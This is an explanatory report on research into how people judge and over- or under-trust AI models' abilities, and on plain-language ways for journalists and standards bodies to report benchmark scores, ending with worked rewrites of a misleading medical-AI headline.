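| Problems that are easy for people | 78% | 66% |
| Problems that are hard for people | 23% | 66% |

In one experiment, half of the participants saw an AI that had a name, seemed to type out its answers and was described as doing things. The other half saw a "black box" described in neutral terms. At the end, everyone chose whether humans or the AI should do ten more easy problems and ten more hard ones. The best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. In the group with the human-like AI, 55% chose this policy and 34% gave the AI all the problems. In the black-box group, 73% chose the best policy and 15% gave the AI all the problems.

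Most people in both groups therefore learned the right lesson from experience. The mistake also had a small effect on results. Giving the AI all 20 problems would solve 13.2 of them on average, compared with 14.4 under the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux had chosen the success rates to make over-use of the AI likely. With under 60 people in each group, the difference in best choices was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). The experiment is good evidence that the effect exists, but weak evidence of how large it would be in an office.

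A third experiment studied easy mistakes in a real product, Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData. Most of its answers are useful, but it sometimes misreads a question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is useless but understandable. Advice on the best brand of baby food is just as useless and much stranger.

Dreyfuss and Raux found real pairs of conversations like this, in which other parents had rated the two answers equally useless but one more reasonable. They showed the reasonable mistakes to 451 current or expectant parents and the strange ones to 454. Afterwards, participants could choose a link to Dewey or to parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable mistakes, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Later, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second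 used Dewey.

The last two figures represent only about 15 people and six people, so they are fragile. The difference in which link people chose is much firmer. Seeing a chatbot make several mistakes is a reason to trust it less, but both groups were judging the same chatbot, and the strange mistakes were no more useless than the others. The parents who rejected the chatbot because of the strange mistakes gave up a tool that usually works. Trusting a chatbot too little in this way could harm a user as much as trusting it too much because of a slogan.

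### From one subject to another

The school questions were all mathematics, but a chatbot's users may ask about anything from physics to tenancy agreements. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people carry a judgement from one question to another. Their *human generalisation function* takes a question and a model's answer to it, and returns how likely a person thinks the model is to get some other question right.

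To measure it, the researchers asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how a model had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks, 57 from the exam-style benchmark MMLU and 22 from the puzzles of BIG-Bench Hard.

For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's minds about how it would do on the other. They saw no reason to judge a model's arithmetic by its answer about a television sitcom. This limits how much performance anthropomorphism can explain, since people are evidently selective, as they would be with a person, and don't take every right answer as a sign of general brilliance.

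These changes of mind are also predictable. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds. On 492 new pairs it scored 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A rule based only on whether the first answer was right scored 0.60, and GPT-4, given ten examples, scored 0.64. BERT predicted a change of mind more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

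People can generalise sensibly from a model's answers and still be wrong about what it can do. Participants who saw a model correctly answer an economics question about income and saving became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, got the economics question right and the arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of who was playing which position in one football puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording. A person who could solve the first puzzle would almost certainly solve the second.

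People can use a stronger model less well than a weaker one if its successes lead them to overestimate it. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can both do arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, and its user soon notices. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Its user sees it do the advanced calculus and reasonably assumes that it can do all of mathematics.

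In a hypothetical case, a user has 100 questions of each of three kinds. The user asks the first model only the arithmetic questions, and it answers all 100 correctly. The user asks the second all 300, and it answers 200 correctly and 100 wrongly. The second model can answer everything the first can and more, but its accuracy in use is 67%, against 100% for the first. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful. If it does more harm, as it might in medicine or engineering, the user is better off with the weaker model.

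To see whether something like this happens with real models, the team scored eight of them on how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. A model scores well if people are confident about the questions it gets right and doubtful about those it gets wrong. The 50% column below is for a user who will rely on a model that is more likely right than wrong, so both kinds of question are weighted equally. The 99% column is for a very cautious user, so the questions the model gets wrong are weighted 99 times as heavily.

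| Model | 50% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.494 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scores best of the eight models in the first column and worst in the second. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

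The numbers don't quite support that. The score in the 99% column almost entirely measures how much people doubt a model on the questions it will get wrong. Judging from the figures, people would give GPT-4 about a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly, and Alpaca about 61%. That tiny difference comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs are BERT's estimates of what people would think. The team also divided each model's result by the best result it could have achieved, so the score doesn't reflect that GPT-4 makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a strong model misses 20 questions in 100 and a weak one misses 60. If users rely on the strong model for 62% of the questions it misses and on the weak one for 61%, the strong model causes about 12 mistakes and the weak one about 37.

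The calculus example shows what could happen. The table shows that people were slightly too confident about GPT-4's weak spots, but not that a cautious user would have been better off with Alpaca.

### The belief that an AI's abilities go together

Someone who calls a model "smart" without naming a subject seems to expect it to be good at most things. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested whether people expect this more of an AI than of a person. In January 2023, 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on the history of art, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set they estimated their own score and the score of a partner, who was either another person or an "AI system". Two-thirds of them then saw the true scores.

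The researchers chose human and AI partners with about the same accuracy. Participants who never saw the true scores expected an AI partner to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12 and a human partner to beat them by 0.8. Seeing the scores reduced this difference but did not eliminate it. By the end, participants with an accurate partner still rated the AI about 0.6 points higher than the human, and those with an inaccurate partner rated it about 0.2 points higher.

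Participants noticed that partners were better at some subjects than others. But they expected an AI's scores in the four subjects to rise and fall together much more than a person's, even after seeing results that showed no such difference. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. It could lead people to underrate an AI in its best subject and overrate it in its worst.

This expectation may not be a bias outside the experiment. The team built its AI partners by choosing a separate language model for each subject, so that the scores would match those of the human partners. An "AI system's" scores in art history and mathematics could therefore come from different models. Real models are more consistent across subjects, as the correlations between benchmarks show, so a person who expects a model with a high score in law to do well in physics too will often be right. The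 risk is in extending the expectation to abilities that benchmarks seldom cover, such as remembering a conversation from last week.

All the models in these experiments are now old. Kelly and colleagues used variants of UnifiedQA and another question-answering system from before ChatGPT. The strongest model Vafa and colleagues tested was GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 answered the school questions. Dreyfuss and Raux say they didn't mean their ChatGPT results to describe the best models. A current model would probably get nearly all 414 questions right. A forecaster who wrote "almost certain" beside each one would then be accurate, and a manager who gave the AI both kinds of problem would be making the best choice.

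In that case, the forecasting errors would shrink because the AI had changed, even if people's habits hadn't. They should persist wherever models still fail at things people find easy, such as the easy prompts in *Humanity's First Exam*, where most failures involved vision. A user who judges a model by human standards and has just watched it prove a theorem has little reason to check whether it can count coffee mugs. Better models could even make people's forecasts worse, because their successes on hard tasks are more impressive and their failures on easy ones are rare enough that a user may not see one until the mistake matters.

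### Whether human-like wording changes people's minds

Critics often argue that if journalists write that a model "thinks" or "understands", readers will expect it to do what a thinking person does. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They took published articles about language models and about recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films, and edited each into two versions with the same content. In one passage, the statement that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" became, in the other version, that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

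Between January and May 2026, American participants each read seven or eight pages of one version and answered questions about AI before and after reading. The team kept the 815 who passed a reading test. The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will match doctors and teachers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society.

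The wording made no substantial difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, and so can provide evidence that an effect is absent, unlike an ordinary significance test. With both technologies combined, 12 of the 13 measures showed evidence of no effect. The other, on whether AI will match teachers, was inconclusive. For language models alone, that measure showed weak evidence of an effect, about what one would expect by chance from so many comparisons.

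To test whether half an hour of reading could change people's minds about AI, the team gave another 97 of the participants articles about its dangers. These readers came to see AI's effect on society as much less positive, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. They also lost confidence in safety testing, although the questions on that subject were different before and after, which may explain some of the drop. Replacing "think" with "mechanisms" didn't change people's views, even though an article clearly can in one sitting.

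An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025), 470 Americans with little technical knowledge watched either no video or one of three short videos about language models. One video explained how the models predict the next word, another showed how to use them as tools, and the third presented them as companions that could connect with people. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought the models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering, having intentions and feeling tired.

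| Type of capacity | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Bodily | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. The video had mentioned five of the 40 capacities, but the effect remained when the team left those out, so viewers were drawing conclusions beyond what the video said. No group generally thought that the models have feelings, but most people credited the models with a fair amount of thinking, whether or not they had watched a video.

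Both results can be true because the studies differed in what they changed and what they asked. Hou and colleagues changed the wording of their articles but kept the content. Chen and colleagues changed the content, so a video suggesting that a model can connect with people gave viewers a new claim to believe. Chen and colleagues also asked questions that were closer to the video's message. Someone can come to think that a chatbot has intentions without changing their mind about who should pay when it gives bad advice. A researcher could test which difference matters more by giving Hou and colleagues' articles to new readers and asking them about the 40 mental capacities.

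The companion video also didn't make people trust the models more. Its viewers rated their trust in the output at 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 for viewers of the video about tools. The study therefore didn't find the last step in the sequence critics fear, in which human-like language leads people to see human-like minds in models and then to trust the models too much.

A follow-up experiment in August 2025 measured the behaviour of 604 new participants. After watching one of the videos, they answered eight difficult factual questions using answers from an invented AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Participants agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had watched. They agreed less often when it contradicted itself (62%), and those who had seen the video about how language models work agreed least often (57%).

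That last result is useful to anyone who writes about AI, because a few minutes learning how a model produces text made people better at spotting answers that contradicted themselves, without making them more sceptical in general. But self-contradiction is an easy fault to see. Participants agreed with Theta at least as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so they couldn't tell a consistent wrong answer from a consistent right one.

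Using the system also weakened the companion video's effect. Viewers who rated the models after working with Theta gave them 5.41 for cognitive capacities, while those who rated them first gave 5.83. Average ratings of these capacities also fell overall, from 5.58 in November 2024 to 5.22 nine months later, although the models improved over that time. The team suggests that people may have become more familiar with the technology. It also screened the two groups differently, which could account for some of the drop. It asked the first group how much they knew about AI and the second how much they used language models.

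### From experiments to slogans

The experiment on wording doesn't show that a phrase such as "PhD-level" is harmless. "The model thinks" and "the model runs a mechanism" can describe the same facts, but "PhD-level expert in anything" makes a claim about ability that "88% on GPQA" doesn't. In that respect it is more like the content of the companion video than like the edited articles. It also describes success at something people find very hard, which is the kind of information that Dreyfuss and Raux's participants overreacted to.

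None of these experiments compared people who had read a benchmark score with people who had read the slogan based on it. Participants saw single answers, scores on trivia sets, articles or videos. The closest evidence comes from earlier studies that Chen and colleagues cite, in which telling people how accurate an AI system was changed how much they relied on it. Those studies show that people respond to a stated score, but not what they think the score covers.

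Researchers could easily test how the description of a score affects what people expect from a model. They could tell one group that a model got 88% on a set of multiple-choice science questions, tell a second that it has "PhD-level" intelligence, and tell a third nothing. Each group would then predict how well the model will do on a chemistry problem, a tax form and counting the b's in "blueberry". If the second group was more confident than the first about only the chemistry problem, "PhD-level" would be a fair summary of the score. If it was also more confident about the tax form and the counting, the phrase would have led people to expect abilities that nobody had tested.

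## Ways of reporting a score in plain language, and evidence on whether they work

Suppose a newspaper prints the headline "New AI is smarter than doctors" after a company tests its model on 400 written medical cases, each with the patient's history and test results. The model names the right diagnosis in 340 cases, or 85%. Family doctors, working alone and without reference books, average 70% on the same cases. But on the 100 cases that are emergencies, the model gets 75 right, while the doctors average 90.

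Researchers, standards bodies and journalists have proposed five main ways to describe a result like this more accurately.

| Proposal | What it adds here | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name the task, not the ability | The model diagnosed written cases | Readers may not know why the task matters |
| Give the margin of error, test setup and human comparison group | 85%, give or take 3.5 points, against family doctors without reference books | A longer sentence with more numbers |
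| Show a profile instead of one total | 75% on emergencies, 88% on the rest | No single winner |
| Report failures beside successes | The model missed 25 emergencies | A well-tested model can look worse than one nobody has tested |
| Test the model on the reader's own work | How it does on one clinic's cases | Days of work, and a small sample |

### Guidance from standards bodies

Naming the task is the easiest change. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) similarly advises testers to define exactly what they are measuring before they start, which limits what they can claim, and to state what they have left out. The guidance, which draws on the work of AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union, gives the example of a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions. That is much narrower than "PhD-level".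 The guidance also recommends human baselines, because without one a reader can't tell whether 10% is a strong score or a poor one. It doesn't cover how to interpret the results, so journalists have to work out for themselves the last steps from score to headline.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) put some of this into practice in a chart caption in its *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The caption explains that ExploitBench tests whether a model can develop a complete attack from a given vulnerability, and that the error bars are 95% confidence intervals. But it also says that a higher success rate indicates greater "cyber capability", which is a wider claim because defending a network also takes cyber capability.

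NIST's main guidance on reporting benchmark results, AI 800-2, is still a draft. NIST introduced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. In early December, the news page of NIST's AI centre listed newer drafts on other subjects but no final version of this one. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft's three practices on analysis and reporting are to quantify uncertainty, share details of the test (including, where possible, results for each question) and qualify claims.

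NIST wrote the draft mainly for technical staff. Another response, The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), asked NIST to acknowledge the non-technical people who also use the results. In July, NIST released draft templates for the documents that companies publish about their models and datasets, which are closer to what an ordinary buyer might see.

Journalists can't report a test setup that the tester never disclosed. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected 101,955 published results for 5,816 models. Of the results checked, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a score for the same model and benchmark, the developers gave none of these settings and the outsiders gave about a sixth.

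A model's setup can greatly affect its score, as Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores showed, but many of the missing settings are technical, such as the maximum length of an answer, and most readers would have no use for them. The team's cards therefore have a plain-language view with three fixed headings: what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. If details of the prompts are missing, the card includes a sentence saying so. People the team interviewed liked the cards, but the team has not yet systematically tested whether they help anyone interpret a score correctly.

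### Profiles and failures

Profiles like the OECD's can cover reliability as well as abilities. Princeton University's comment recommends that testers add a reliability profile to the usual accuracy score. The profile would show whether a model gives the same result each time, handles reworded instructions, can predict when it is likely to fail, and avoids serious harm when it does.

Consistency matters because a company can give someone else the tasks that a model always fails, but has to check everything if the failures change from run to run. Severity matters too, because returning an answer in the wrong format and deleting a company's database each count as one failure in an ordinary score. In the researchers' tests of 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly.

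Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* shows how much a single score can leave out when chatbots answer questions about the news. Claude had the highest average score for the quality of its sources, yet 41% of its answers contained at least one false claim, compared with 25% for Gemini. A headline writer could truthfully call Claude the best or one of the worst, depending on the measure. The false-claim rate also doesn't reflect how serious an error is. A share price that is off by a few dollars counts against an answer as much as Gemini's statement that Arkansas health insurance premiums were rising by at least 65%, when the approved average increase was about 22%.

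The disadvantage of a profile is that readers have to decide which parts matter to them. That is easy for someone who wants a chatbot for news and cares most about false claims, but harder for someone who wants a general assistant and sees nine conflicting scores.

### Newsrooms that write their own tests

CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) argues that the tests AI companies use rarely measure what matters in a newsroom. CJR is the *Columbia Journalism Review*. The article describes a workshop at which 23 journalists discussed what a news benchmark should cover. They identified six uses:

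- extracting information
- searching by meaning
- summarising
- adapting content to other formats
- background research
- fact-checking

They also found it hard to turn these into one shared test, because newsrooms work in different ways and their most realistic test material may be confidential.

CJR therefore recommends that each newsroom also write "fail tests" based on its own priorities. Its best example is GPT-5, which OpenAI said had better visual reasoning. In CJR's tests, the model was slightly better at finding out when and where a photo was taken and who took it. But the investigative group Bellingcat found it much worse than an older OpenAI model at working out a location from the image itself. An editor who needed a model for that task and relied on the phrase "visual reasoning" could have switched to GPT-5 and got worse results. CJR's earlier article *I Tested How Well AI Tools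 Work for Journalism* (2025) found some tools good enough for summarising meetings but disastrous for research. Models have improved a great deal since, so these results are not a guide to today's tools, but they do give newsrooms a reason to run such tests.

In *From Vibes to Scores*, Jonathan Soma of Columbia University teaches journalists to build a benchmark. Aspen Digital's *Benchmarks 101* (2025) is a primer on reading AI performance claims critically. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method that NIST released in August to help organisations design tests around their own aims.

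A home-made test is usually small. With 50 questions, the margin of error can be as wide as 14 points either way, so the test can identify a tool that fails half the time but not which of two good tools is better. The newsroom also has to repeat the test whenever it considers a new model.

### An experiment with five kinds of information

All these proposals assume that people make better decisions when they know more about an AI's strengths and weaknesses. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 272 American adults. Participants read a short table of facts about a real Californian, such as age, education and working hours, and judged whether the person earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, they made 40 judgements, with a bonus for accuracy, and learned after each one whether they had been right.

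One group worked alone. The other four saw predictions from an AI that was right in 32 of the 40 cases (80%), and were given different amounts of information about it.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction, after a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
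| The prediction, the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI. They were also the only groups to beat the AI's own 80%, though the better one did so by just one case in 40. They scored 3.5 and 2.5 points higher than the group that saw only the prediction. Judging by the figures, the standard error for a difference between two groups is about 1.7 points, so the 3.5-point gain is borderline and the 2.5-point gain could easily be chance.

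Telling people that the AI was right 80% of the time, the statement most like a benchmark score, hardly changed their results, though it raised the odds that they agreed with the AI by about 31%. The more useful information varied from case to case, which helped people decide *when* to agree.

That information could also mislead. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that the AI made eight mistakes, four with suitably low confidence and four with confidence that was too high. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, people who also saw the confidence figure had 39% lower odds of following the AI's mistakes when its confidence was low, but nearly three times the odds when its confidence was high. The figures for accuracy on similar people had the same two effects. A capability label on a language model could similarly mislead people if it listed a strength that the model didn't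 have.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about such labels. The AI was a small program that sorted people into two income groups, and a chatbot's strengths are much harder to describe in one number. The "strengths and weaknesses" were presented as an accuracy figure beside each case, not a written profile that someone reads once. Participants also got constant feedback, which newspaper readers don't. The researchers recruited the group without AI separately, so it may have differed from the others in ways that affected its score.

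The earlier trials that Behzad and colleagues review broadly agree with their own. People trust an AI more when they see a high accuracy figure, and confidence scores can help them judge when to trust it. But in one study, people who got too much information about a model followed its advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Adding every caveat to an article could therefore make readers worse at judging the model.

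### "New AI is smarter than doctors", rewritten

A better headline for the medical test would be:

> AI beats family doctors on written cases but misses more emergencies

This is 11 words instead of six. It keeps the task, the comparison group and the most important failure, but omits the size of both differences and the conditions of the test. An editor with less room could print "AI beats doctors at diagnosing written cases", which is one word longer than the original. "AI misses more emergencies than doctors" is as short as the original and just as true, but it gives the opposite impression because each headline leaves out half of the result.

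One sentence has room for the numbers:

> A new AI model correctly diagnosed 85% of 400 written cases, compared with 70% for family doctors working without reference books. But it got only 75 of the 100 emergencies right, while the doctors averaged 90.

A reader can now see that the model's overall lead is large and that its weakness is serious. The sentence still leaves out who ran the test, the margin of error and the fact that the model never dealt with a patient. A short paragraph can include these:

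> A new AI model correctly diagnosed 85% of 400 written medical cases, give or take about 3.5 points, in a test by the company that makes it. Family doctors, working alone and without reference books, averaged 70%. The doctors did better than the model on the 100 emergencies, averaging 90 correct diagnoses to its 75. Every case came with the patient's history and test results, so the test didn't measure how well the model would question a patient or decide which tests to order.

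The paragraph gives a doctor enough to judge whether the result applies to their own work. It still omits the model's effort setting and whether any of the cases could have been in its training data. It is also about 80 words long, and a reader who stops after the first sentence won't learn about the emergencies. A journalist who expects readers to stop there should mention the emergencies earlier.

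### The case for short verdicts

The policy specialists Reuel and colleagues interviewed said people in their field need clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical details. The cards avoid false precision by giving no letter grades or pass marks, but this leaves busy officials to make the judgement themselves. If careful writers won't say which model is better, those officials will probably get the answer from a company's launch page.

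Qualifications can also hide real progress. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose enormously in 2026 whichever setup testers used, so an article that spent most of its length on the difference between the setups could be accurate and still leave readers unaware of how much scores had risen. In the medical example, the model was right in 88% of the cases that weren't emergencies, while the doctors averaged 63%. If a clinic ignores the model because of a list of caveats, some patients may get a worse diagnosis than they could have had.

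These are good arguments for short reports, but not for the word "smarter", since naming the task in the headline took only one more word. They also suggest keeping the caveats that would change what a reader does. A report can omit the margin of 3.5 points when the lead is 15 points, but would have to include it if the lead were one point. A report of almost any length has to mention the emergencies, because a clinic that knows about them would use the model differently.

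Sometimes a broad verdict is the most informative one. If a new model beats its predecessor by a wide margin on 30 of 32 varied tests, most people would learn more from "better at almost everything we tested" than from 32 separate scores.
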